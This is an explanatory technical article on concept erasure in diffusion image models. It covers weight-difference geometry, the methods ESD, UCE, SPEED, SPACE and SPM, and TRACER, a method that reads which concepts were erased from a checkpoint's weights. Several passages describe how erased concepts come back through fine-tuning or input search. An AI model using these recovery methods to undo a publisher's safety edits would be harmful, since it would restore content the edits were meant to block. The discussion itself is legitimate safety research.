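# How close concept-erased image models stay to their original weights

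## Checkpoints, weight differences and concept erasure

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing something specific, such as a painter's style, a kind of building or a real person's face. Most methods do this by editing the generator's weights, the hundreds of millions of learned numbers that determine how a text prompt becomes a picture. A checkpoint is a file that holds all of a model's weights at one moment. Erasure starts from the original (or base) checkpoint and produces an erased checkpoint. A derivative is anything people later make from either checkpoint by training it further or combining it with other checkpoints.

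The original and erased checkpoints have the same layout, so anyone who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what the edit changed. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which researchers often use to test erasure, are free to download. The size and shape of the difference affect how easily someone can undo the edit.

### How a prompt steers a diffusion model

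Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to an image and have a network predict that noise; the training loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time, until a clean image remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation needed by moving this process into a compressed space. They used an autoencoder, in which one network compresses images into small arrays called latents and another expands latents back into images. The denoising network, a U-Net, works only on the latents.

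A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The makers of Stable Diffusion version 1 used a ready-made encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and kept it fixed, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1* page. Checkpoints in this family have several parts. CompVis, the research group behind the model, released *stable-diffusion-v1-4* with separate folders for the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder. Many erasure methods change only the U-Net.

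Prompt and picture meet in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. For each position in the half-finished image, such a layer computes a query vector; for each token of the prompt it computes a key vector and a value vector. With φ for the image features and τ for the text vectors:

Q = W_Q φ,  K = W_K τ,  V = W_V τ

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are weight matrices, d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns match scores into proportions that add up to one. The match between query and key determines how strongly a word affects a given position, and the value determines what the word contributes there. In a picture of a church by a lake, positions in the upper half might match the key for "church", and those lower down the key for "lake".

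In a cross-attention layer, the text vectors pass only through the key and value matrices. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* to teach Stable Diffusion new concepts from a handful of photographs. They first fine-tuned (trained further) the whole U-Net on pictures of moongates, the circular gateways of Chinese gardens. The cross-attention layers hold only about 5% of the parameters, but they changed far more, relative to their size, than the other layers did. Retraining just the key and value matrices was then enough to teach the new concept. Erasure removes a concept instead of adding one, but the same matrices are a natural place to cut the link between a word and its image.

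Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?* that the newer generators FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers instead of a U-Net, so edits of this kind target the layers that first take in the text. They add that most erasure methods were developed on U-Nets.

### Why publishers edit weights

*VisualErase* (2026), a paper on a recent erasure method, traces the need for erasure to the training data. Image generators learn from web-scale collections that nobody can filter exhaustively, so they can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content. A publisher could filter the data more strictly and retrain the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. The retraining did not fully work, since on a standard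 set of 4,703 test prompts a detector still flagged 417 images from the retrained model, compared with 796 from version 1.4. A publisher could also filter the output, but users can switch that filter off once the code is public.

The remaining option is to change the model itself after training. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that steer the image away from a concept while it forms, methods that fine-tune the weights with an erasure objective, and methods that compute new weights from a formula. Steering leaves the checkpoint unchanged, so there is no weight difference to study, and anyone who has the file can run it without the steering. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that most existing methods modify the pretrained weights.

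Companies also use fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of it on the company's FLUX.2 models before release, on top of filtering the training data. The company reports that this fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities to abusive sexual imagery by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. It says it did the work before release because nobody can withdraw all the copies once a model is out. Its tests did not directly measure whether the suppression survives further fine-tuning by users.

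### Erased Stable Diffusion

Many later fine-tuning methods reuse the training objective of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. To erase a concept, ESD needs only its name, not images. It trains one copy of the original checkpoint, using a second, frozen copy as the teacher.

Suppose the concept is "Van Gogh". At each training step the frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished image twice, once with the prompt and once without any prompt. The gap between the two predictions is the direction in which the painter's name pulls the image. Ordinary generation exaggerates this pull, by a technique called classifier-free guidance, to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. ESD turns it round. The training copy, given the prompt, has to match the no-prompt prediction with the pull subtracted:

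ε(x, c, t) ← ε₀(x, t) − η [ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

In this formula, ε is the noise prediction of the copy being trained, ε₀ is the prediction of the frozen original, x is the noisy image, t is the time step, c is the concept's name, and η sets the strength of the push away from the concept. After training, this negative guidance is built into the weights, so a prompt with the painter's name steers the image away from the painter's style.

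The effect of erasure depends on which layers are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the U-Net's other layers. ESD-x removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles nearly intact. ESD-u also removes traces of his style from images in other styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for concepts that should be removed whatever the prompt. In a small user study (13 people, five contemporary artists and series), participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely an image was to be by the same artist as a set of real works. Imitations by the unedited model scored 3.21, slightly above genuine works by similar artists at 3.16. After ESD-x, the imitations scored 1.12.

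Objects are harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u checkpoints, each with one everyday object class erased, and ran an image classifier on the output. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, while recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Church was the hardest class to erase, with recognition falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edit tended to remove crosses but leave the building. The baseline for any later claim that churches "came back" in such a checkpoint is therefore about 54%, not zero.

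ESD changes the model's weights gradually through training, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the best-known formula-based method, solves for new key and value matrices in one step.

### Measuring the weight difference

Let W be a weight matrix in the original model, W′ its counterpart in the erased checkpoint, and Δ their difference. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, written ‖W‖ here, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Like any matrix, Δ can also be split into simple pieces, which show how many directions it uses. Each piece takes the part of the input along one direction and maps it to the output along another, scaled by a strength called a singular value. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of Δ, σ₂ the next, and so on.

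| Quantity | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | Δ = W′ − W | What the edit added to this matrix, entry by entry |
| Relative change | ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖ | Size of the edit as a fraction of the original matrix |
| Rank | number of σᵢ above zero | How many independent directions the edit uses at all |
| Stable rank | ‖Δ‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁² | How many directions it uses when weak ones count for little |

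For example, let ‖W‖ be 50 and let Δ have singular values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The relative change is about 1%. Δ has rank 3, but its stable rank is about 1.04 because nearly all of the edit lies along a single direction.

A low relative change means that a matrix has stayed close to its original values, and *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in satellite-image models, uses the measure this way. Real erasures can produce very small relative changes. The smallest that Deng and colleagues found in any edited matrix was around one part in ten thousand. The effect on pictures may still not be small. The edited matrix turns an input vector c into Wc + Δc, and the second term depends on how closely c aligns with the strong direction of Δ. If that direction is close to the text vector for "church", the edit acts at full strength on church prompts and barely affects a prompt about lakes.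 Relative change does not show this difference because it in effect averages over every possible input. The effect also depends on the model. Ziv and Sharif found that a slight disturbance of the weights can drastically change the next step of generators sped up to work in one to four steps.

Rank is a poor tool for comparing stored checkpoints because, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) explain in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, a tiny disturbance can change it. Stable rank barely changes under small errors, and for a non-zero matrix it always lies between 1 and the rank. For example, an n-by-n matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has full rank n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. Stable rank is harder to use when adding and subtracting checkpoints, because the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks, which is impossible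 for ordinary rank. Two weight differences that each look one-directional can add up to one spread over many directions if their strong parts cancel.

A low stable rank also has to be judged against a baseline. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares updates with random matrices and finds that random noise is too easy a baseline, because even the difference between two unrelated trained checkpoints has a stable rank well below that of noise. Rounding can also distort the measurement. Publishers usually release checkpoints in bf16, a format that keeps 8 significant bits of each weight and so can be off by up to about 0.4%. An edit of one part in ten thousand, spread evenly over a matrix, would mostly be lost to rounding, and what remained could look like high-rank noise.

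Fine-tuning does not necessarily change weights along only a few directions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after a language model was trained further on a large body of code, roughly half of all the available directions were needed to account for 90% of the weight difference. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that when a small language model learned a single edit, fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the difference in most layers. Erasing one concept is more like making a single edit, but neither experiment involved images, so the number of directions has to be measured for each erasure method.

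### LoRA

Some edits have low rank by design. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap way to fine-tune large models: freeze each weight matrix W and train only a small addition to it, so that the layer uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r, the number of columns of B. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and r = 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust a million. People share such additions, which they also call LoRAs, as small separate files that teach an image generator a style or a character. A user can keep the LoRA apart or merge it by storing W + BA as the new weights. Hu and colleagues note that the merge is reversible, since subtracting BA gives back W.

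Some concept-erasure methods also use LoRAs. The designer chooses the LoRA's rank r, which limits the weight difference to rank at most r, so a low rank is not evidence about the concept.

### What closeness allows

If an erased checkpoint lies close to its original and differs from it along only a few directions, what can someone do with that fact, and what does it fail to show?

Subtracting Δ from the erased checkpoint gives back the original, apart from rounding. This is no use to someone who already has the original, which can still draw churches. The arithmetic matters more when the files are not a matched pair. Someone may have trained an erased checkpoint further and want the concept back without losing the new skill, or may want to use a LoRA made for the original on the erased version, which means computing W + Δ + BA. The publisher may also have kept the original private or not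 disclosed which concepts it removed. A small, simple Δ should make the work easier in all these cases, but experiments are needed to show how much easier.

Closeness to the original weights doesn't show whether the concept is still in the erased checkpoint. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two outcomes that look the same from outside. The edit may divert the prompt, so that the model avoids the concept but can still draw it, or it may destroy that ability. They tested ESD-x on ten kinds of object and three art styles. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 3.6% of images made with ordinary prompts, and in 65.9% after a search for an input vector that would bring it out. This increase, measured on the erased checkpoint alone, is evidence of avoidance.

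Recovering a concept by subtracting Δ doesn't show that it survived erasure, because Δ comes from the original weights and brings the concept back with it. Churches could return this way even if the erasure had destroyed every trace of them. Fine-tuning the erased checkpoint is a better test, though an imperfect one, since the new training images also introduce the concept. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light fine-tuning restored erased objects in high quality after both ESD and UCE. Gandikota and colleagues had presented ESD as permanent and as safe against users who have the weights.

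## Closed-form edits: why one erased concept is a nearly one-directional change

ESD finds its new weights by training, so the size and shape of its weight difference are unknown until measured. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes its new weights with a formula that limits in advance how many directions the difference can use. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad et al., 2023) presents UCE as a single method for erasing styles and objects, reducing unwanted content, and correcting stereotypes such as showing CEOs as mostly male. An edit takes less than a minute and needs no training images.

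### The least-squares problem

UCE changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers and solves for each one separately. Let W be one of these matrices. To erase "church", the editor takes its text vector c₁ (the target) and the text vector c* of a replacement (the anchor). For a painter's name, the anchor can be "art". The edited matrix W + Δ should give nearly the same output for the target as W gave for the anchor, so (W + Δ)c₁ ≈ Wc*. The editor can also list concepts to retain, and Δc₀ should be close to zero for each text vector c₀ on that list.

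With several concepts, the target vectors become the columns of a matrix C₁, their anchors the columns of C* in the same order, and the retained vectors the columns of C₀. The edit is the Δ that minimises

α‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC*‖² + β‖ΔC₀‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The first term measures how far the erased concepts land from their anchors, the second how much the retained concepts move, and the third the overall size of the change. The weights α and β follow the notation of *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The original method sets both to one and gets the effect of the third term by adding one unit vector per coordinate of the text space to the retained list.

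This is ordinary least squares, so the minimum lies where the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. Dropping a common factor of 2:

α(WC₁ + ΔC₁ − WC*)C₁ᵀ + βΔC₀C₀ᵀ + λΔ = 0

Collecting everything that contains Δ on the left gives

Δ(αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ + λI) = αW(C* − C₁)C₁ᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the edit:

Δ = αW(C* − C₁)C₁ᵀ(αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The inverse always exists when λ is positive, because λI adds a positive amount in every direction. Without λI, a short list of concepts would leave most directions of the text space undetermined.

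### What the formula fixes about the rank

The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor. One factor here is C₁ᵀ, which has one row per target vector. The rank of Δ therefore cannot exceed the number of independent target vectors, whatever W is and however many concepts the editor retains. With a single target the edit has the form

Δ = u vᵀ,  u = αW(c* − c₁),  v = M⁻¹c₁

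where M is the bracket. Every input moves along the same output direction u, by an amount that depends only on its overlap with v. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) builds its analysis on the same fact, that an update for one target and one token has rank at most one.

A name such as "Van Gogh" can take several tokens, but UCE aligns only the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor, so a long name still contributes one column to C₁. Listing "church", "cathedral" and "chapel" as separate targets gives a Δ of rank up to three.

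W also sits at the far left of the formula, so it factors out of the edited matrix:

W + Δ = W[I + α(C* − C₁)C₁ᵀM⁻¹]

Nothing inside the square brackets depends on W, so the edited layer behaves exactly as if W had stayed the same and each text vector had first been multiplied by one fixed matrix. If the editor uses the same lists and weights throughout, this matrix is the same for all the key and value matrices in the U-Net. UCE thus amounts to changing the text vectors before they reach the original layers, which fits the finding in *Erased or Dormant?* that light fine-tuning brought UCE-erased objects back in high quality.

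### A two-dimensional example

Let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, c₁ = (1, 0) the vector for "church" and c* = (0, 1) the anchor, with α = 1, β = 0 and λ = 0.1. Then M has 1.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, v is c₁ divided by 1.1, and u is (−1, 1). The edit is

Δ = [−0.91 0; 0.91 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The second column is zero, so Δ has rank one. The edited matrix sends the church vector to about (0.09, 0.91), nearly the anchor, and leaves the anchor itself at (0, 1). With β = 0, UCE reduces to an older method called TIME, which changes a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red.

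The Frobenius norm of Δ is about 1.29 and that of W is 1.41, so the relative change in two dimensions is 91%. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have 768 coordinates. If W is the identity in 768 dimensions and the two concepts still lie along two of the axes, Δ has the same norm, but the norm of W grows to √768, about 27.7, and the relative change falls to 4.6%. The edit redirects "church" almost completely in both cases. The relative change is smaller in 768 dimensions only because W has many more directions that the edit leaves unchanged.

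λ sets how far the edit goes. At λ = 0 the church vector lands exactly on the anchor and the relative change is 5.1%. At λ = 1 it stops halfway, at (0.5, 0.5), and the change is 2.6%. The distance between target and anchor matters as well, because u contains c* − c₁. If the anchor had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the target, the same λ of 0.1 would give a relative change of only 1.5%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, use this relation on purpose. Their method computes the anchor as the point nearest the target within a space spanned by several safe concepts, and a richer space generally makes the edit smaller.

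The norm of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on images. In a toy experiment in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, halving the cross-attention weights, a 50% relative change by the usual measure, barely affected pictures of a cat, while a small rotation of the same weights visibly changed the cat.

### Protecting the neighbours

The example left out neighbouring concepts, which the edit can also disturb. Suppose a third concept, "castle", has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with "church". The edit moves it to about (0.05, 1.35), 60% as far as it moves the church vector. The retained list is meant to limit this movement. With "castle" on the list and β = 1, the castle vector ends at (0.53, 0.87), having moved only 8% as far as the church vector.

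Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with one target, the edit disturbs a retained concept by at least a fixed fraction of how much it disturbs the target. The fraction depends on how much the two vectors overlap after the formula rescales them. The retained list lowers the fraction, but usually not to zero, because least squares trades one error against another. A retained vector at right angles to all the others does not move, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they claim to prove that the error on the retained concepts always stays above zero. Real text vectors do overlap, however, and the errors grow with the number of targets.

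Li and colleagues' own method, SPEED, confines the edit to the null space of C₀, which contains the directions at right angles to all the retained vectors. SPEED finds these directions by singular value decomposition, builds a matrix P that projects onto them, and solves for an edit of the form ΔP. Since PC₀ = 0, the edit leaves the outputs for the retained vectors unchanged whatever Δ is. The table compares the edits on the church example, all with λ = 0.1, and uses only the basic null-space step for SPEED.

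| Edit | "Church" (1, 0) goes to | "Castle" (0.6, 0.8) goes to | Rank of Δ | Relative change in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, nothing retained | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 1.35) | 1 | 4.6% |
| UCE, "castle" retained | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.53, 0.87) | 1 | 5.3% |
| Null-space edit, "castle" retained | (0.14, 0.86) | (0.60, 0.80) | 1 | 5.5% |

The protected edits are slightly larger than the unprotected one. They can use only the part of the church vector that "castle" does not share, so they have to change the weights more along that direction. Better behaviour on other prompts can therefore require moving the weights further from the original.

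SPEED has fewer directions available for its edit as the retained list grows. Each independent retained vector removes one dimension from the null space, and with 768 of them nothing is left. In practice the editor then has to include some directions that retained concepts use a little. Li and colleagues found that such a plain null-space edit could do worse than UCE. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the effect on four other painters' styles with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far two sets of images differ. The average was 50.4 for the plain null-space edit, 44.5 for UCE and 29.4 for SPEED. Nearly half of SPEED's gain came from shortening the list. It drops the retained concepts that the erasure would hardly affect, then adds slight variations of the rest. It also holds fixed the two inputs that never vary, the start-of-text token and the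 empty prompt.

### How well the edits erase

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on the ten-object test from the ESD paper, with 500 images per class and without a list of concepts to preserve. Recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine classes stayed about the same. For churches, it fell from 73.8% to 8.4%, compared with 54.2% under ESD-u. Any claim that churches "came back" therefore has a much lower baseline in a UCE checkpoint than in an ESD-u checkpoint. ESD-u did better only on garbage trucks.

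Styles are harder to erase. Li and colleagues used a CLIP score to measure how closely images match the words "Van Gogh", where a higher score means a closer match. The original model scored 28.75, UCE 28.10 and SPEED 26.29, so UCE barely weakened the style by this measure.

The formula works less well when it erases many concepts at once. In their largest test, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and retained the rest. Image quality held up with as many as 100 artists erased but collapsed at 500, where the FID against real photographs rose from 14.5 to 72.4. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images at all. The geometry may also have contributed, because at most 768 of the 1,000 vectors can be linearly independent. In general, no matrix could therefore map all 1,000 exactly as required, and an edit that erases 500 artists can use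 up to 500 directions.

Li and colleagues found problems after far fewer erasures. When they erased 100 celebrities with UCE, a face recogniser identified none of them, but only 21% of the celebrities they had meant to keep, down from 90%. SPEED left 6% of the erased celebrities and 86% of the others recognisable, and the edit took about five seconds. The UCE result is hard to reconcile with the 100 artists that Gandikota and colleagues erased safely, though different concepts and retained lists probably explain much of the gap.

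A publisher may also erase concepts one at a time, as requests come in. Each edit then adds a rank-one piece, so after N edits Δ has rank at most N. The side effects also add up, partly because an edit can move the anchor. In the church example with "castle" retained, the anchor was not on the retained list, and the edit moved it from (0, 1) to (0.56, 0.44). A later edit that sends "Monet" to the same anchor would use this shifted target. The method in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* preserves the shared anchor while solving for each new edit.

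### SPACE: sparse weights, not a sparse difference

UCE works less well on bigger models. Stable Diffusion XL has about 340 million key and value weights, against 19 million in version 1.5. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) found that UCE hardly erased Van Gogh's style from the larger model. A classifier still recognised the style in 86% of images, compared with 100% before the edit. Strengthening the edit did not help.

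SPACE adds one more penalty to the UCE objective, the sum of the absolute values of all the edited weights. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. It also has a corner at zero, so a single formula no longer gives the solution. SPACE instead repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes. At the end, 80 to 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero, and the edited matrices compress to 188 MB, down from 630 MB. The same procedure without the sparsity penalty did not erase the style, which is good evidence that the sparsity caused the erasure.

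The penalty applies to the new weights W + Δ, not to Δ. Wherever a weight becomes zero, Δ equals minus the old weight, so a sparse result requires a large, dense Δ. If the original weights followed a bell curve, setting even the smallest 80% of them to zero would give a relative change of about 59%. The method also doesn't limit the rank of Δ. A SPACE checkpoint is therefore unlikely to be close to its original in any of the senses that apply to UCE.

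The erasure also affects other styles. After SPACE erased Van Gogh, the classifier still recognised his style in 72% of images, but it recognised Picasso's in only 58%, down from 100%. Novello and Tonello describe the method as the best trade-off between erasing and preserving, and their numbers for Hokusai and Monet are good, but in this case the edit damaged Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's.

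### SPM: one dimension by design

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, start from the opposite end and simply decide that the edit will have one direction. Their adapter, called SPM (for concept-semipermeable membrane), leaves W frozen and adds a term to the layer's output:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) v_sig

The vector v_reg determines how strongly an input x triggers the adapter, and v_sig is the signal the adapter adds. The adapter is equivalent to adding v_sig v_regᵀ, a rank-one LoRA, to the layer's weights. Each adapted layer has its own pair of vectors, and together the pairs add about 0.05% to the model's size.

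Unlike UCE, SPM learns its vectors by training. Its erasing objective resembles ESD's negative guidance. Given the target concept, the adapted model is trained to match the original model's prediction for a surrogate concept, by default the empty prompt, with an extra push away from the target. A second objective is meant to protect other concepts by penalising any change in the model's predictions for other text vectors, with those far from the target sampled more often.

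At generation time, the program also compares the prompt with the concept's name and scales the adapter accordingly, so a prompt that names Van Gogh gets the full erasing signal and a prompt about Picasso gets much less. An SPM used this way has no single Δ, since the effective weights differ from prompt to prompt. Merging it into a checkpoint means choosing one fixed scale and losing this protection for other concepts. Because an SPM is a separate file, users can also attach it to other models, which Lyu and colleagues did without retraining.

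They erased Mickey Mouse with adapters of dimension 1, 2, 4 and 8 to test whether one dimension is enough. The CLIP error rate in the table is the share of images that a classifier assigns to the surrogate instead of to Mickey, so a higher rate means stronger erasure. The last column gives the change in pictures of Snoopy, which the adapter should leave unchanged.

| Adapter dimension | CLIP score for "Mickey" | CLIP error rate | FID for Snoopy |
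|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.9 | 2.5% | – |
| 1 | 63.0 | 13.5% | 31.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 15.3% | 32.1 |
| 4 | 62.7 | 14.9% | 31.2 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 16.6% | 32.0 |

Lyu and colleagues see no trend, and the differences are small. But the erasure is mild in every row, and another of their tests suggests why. With both safeguards switched off, a one-dimensional adapter reached an error rate of 78.9%, but it badly distorted pictures of other characters, and the FID for Snoopy rose to 103.5. So the safeguards, not the number of dimensions, were limiting the erasure, and extra dimensions had little chance to show a benefit. Lyu and colleagues say that Mickey is already gone from the pictures with the safeguards on, and that further gains in the score come from changes to things like the background. Even if they are right, the experiment covers only one cartoon character in one model.

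### Low rank by design and low rank by measurement

| Method | Limit on the rank of Δ in one matrix | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Number of independent target vectors | The factor C₁ᵀ in the formula |
| SPEED | As for UCE, or the dimension of the null space if that is smaller | The same factor, and the projection P |
| SPM | 1 | One pair of vectors per layer |
| SPACE | None | The penalty acts on the weights, not on Δ |
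| ESD | None | Training can move every weight in the chosen layers |

For UCE, SPEED and SPM, the limit on the rank of Δ is known before the edit runs and doesn't depend on the concept being erased. UCE would produce a rank-one Δ for "church", for "Europe" or for a made-up word, because the editor supplies one vector each time. Any departure from a single direction comes from outside the formula, through rounding when someone saves the file or through extra targets such as synonyms.

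Evidence that a concept itself takes up few directions has to come from a method that could have used many. An ESD checkpoint could provide it if the singular values of its Δ fell off much faster than those of a comparable fine-tuning run. The SPM ablation is weaker evidence of the same kind, since allowing up to eight dimensions in training brought little improvement. UCE's failure on Stable Diffusion XL is evidence against the idea, but it is inconclusive, since one direction may have been too few or the edit may have used the wrong one.

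The formula does not fix the size of the edit in the same way. The 4.6% in the example is for an identity matrix and two concepts at right angles. In a real model, the size depends on W, λ and the choice of anchor. Deng and colleagues measured far smaller changes in some erased checkpoints.

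## TRACER: what the weight difference of an erased model reveals

The UCE formula builds the weight difference from the text vectors of the erased words, so someone who has the difference can in principle recover the words. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues turned this idea into a program called TRACER, which compares an erased checkpoint with its public original and lists the concepts the publisher removed. It generates no images, and the user does not need to know which erasure method the publisher used or how many concepts were removed.

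TRACER reveals which concepts the publisher chose to erase, information the publisher may have wanted to keep private. It does not restore any of those concepts. It also tests, across many methods, whether erasure leaves a readable change in the weights.

### How a difference points to words

For a single UCE edit, the weight difference is Δ = u vᵀ, where v is on the input side and u is on the output side. TRACER examines the input side. For an edit to respond strongly to "church" and weakly to other words, v must lie near the text vector for "church".

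In the two-dimensional church example with nothing retained, v points exactly along the church vector, so all of Δ's strength (its squared norm) lies along "church" and none along the anchor. "Castle" scores 36% because its vector overlaps with the church vector, although nobody erased castles. Adding "castle" to the retained list changes the direction of v, and the shares become 70% for "church", 0.5% for "castle" and 30% for the anchor. "Church" still scores highest, but the anchor now scores quite high, although the editor never targeted it.

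Training leaves a similar trace for a different reason. In a layer that computes y = Wc, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is g cᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to y. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore adds a term to Δ whose input direction is a vector the layer received during training. ESD-x trains only on the concept's name, so its key and value matrices receive only the token vectors of that short prompt. Under plain gradient descent, the input directions of Δ would all lie in the span of those few vectors. In practice this holds only approximately, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately. The argument does not depend on the training objective, which helps explain why one program can analyse models erased by very different methods.

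Some methods change layers that receive image features instead of text vectors. For these layers, TRACER compares Δ with the inputs they receive when the network processes a prompt containing the candidate word.

The problem is harder when several concepts have been erased, because the singular value decomposition of Δ does not separate the words. When two directions have similar strength, any rotation of the pair fits equally well. TRACER therefore looks for a group of words whose vectors together account for the difference. It discounts the directions that most words share, since common words would otherwise match almost any difference. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point at which no remaining word stands out.

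### Tests on image and video models

The tests cover three image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and two video generators (CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1), with 14 erasure methods for images and two for video. The pool of objects to erase contains the ten classes of the ESD test, such as church, and ten others, such as zebra, pizza and violin. Deng and colleagues erased between 1 and 20 objects at once and had TRACER search a list of 1,000 object names. A run succeeded only if TRACER returned exactly the erased set. A list of 1,000 names contains about eight trillion possible sets of five, so a high score cannot come from guessing.

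The table gives the percentage of checkpoints for which TRACER recovered the exact set. It includes every method that scored below 100% anywhere and a selection of the others. A dash marks a set size that was not tested. For the image models, these are mostly sizes at which the method stopped erasing reliably or damaged the model.

| Original model | Erasure method | 1 object | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
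| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | 100 | 100 | 94 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ConceptPrune | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | STEREO | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AdvUnlearn | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Meta-Unlearning | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | UCE | 100 | 100 | 94 | – | – |
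| FLUX.1 | EraseAnything | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | VideoEraser | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Wan2.1 | VideoEraser | 100 | 90 | – | – | – |

Ten of the twelve methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 100% at every size. They include AdvUnlearn, STEREO and Meta-Unlearning, which are designed to resist attempts to bring the concept back. Making a concept harder to recover evidently does not hide which concept was erased. The results for AdvUnlearn and Meta-Unlearning cover only single concepts.

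The results for painters' styles were almost the same. Across all three image models, the only result below 100% was 92%, for ESD with ten styles erased together.

The 100% scores for sets of twenty objects may rest on a single combination of concepts, because the pool held only twenty objects. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The score for ESD with five objects is 94% in the main comparison but 100% in a later test. For SPEED with five concepts, TRACER counted the concepts correctly in 92% of checkpoints in one test, but another test reports exact recovery in 100%, which requires a correct count every time. Deng and colleagues may have used different batches of checkpoints, but either way, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

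### Comparison with other approaches

An attacker could also compare the two models' behavior, and Deng and colleagues built two baselines that do this. One generates images for every candidate word with both models and looks for the concept that has faded most. The other adapts a membership inference attack, which normally tests whether a given picture was in a model's training data, and ranks concepts by how much the model's error on matching pictures grew after erasure.

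All three approaches searched the same 1,000 names and received the true number of erased concepts. The table shows the share of erased concepts each one found.

| Erasure method | Concepts erased | Membership inference | Comparing images | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 | 42% | 82% | 100% |
| ESD | 5 | 4.8% | 16.2% | 100% |
| UCE | 1 | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| UCE | 5 | 14% | 36.6% | 100% |
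| SPEED | 1 | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| SPEED | 5 | 42.4% | 38.8% | 100% |

Comparing images failed to identify the single concept that ESD erased in 18% of checkpoints, probably because ESD also damaged other concepts. In the ten-object test, ESD-u weakened the classes it was supposed to keep, so a weakened concept was not necessarily a target. The weight difference Δ separates targets from collateral damage better, because a related concept can weaken without lying along one of Δ's main input directions.

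TRACER finished in seconds, between 150 and 137,000 times faster than the two baselines on image models and between 133 and 20,000 times faster on video models. This makes long word lists practical, because the baselines need new images or new tests for every word, while TRACER's running time grows only modestly as the list gets longer. The longest list in the timing test had 70,000 entries.

### What the ablations suggest about the difference

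Deng and colleagues also removed parts of TRACER one at a time and measured how many of five erased concepts it still found.

| Version of TRACER | ESD | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
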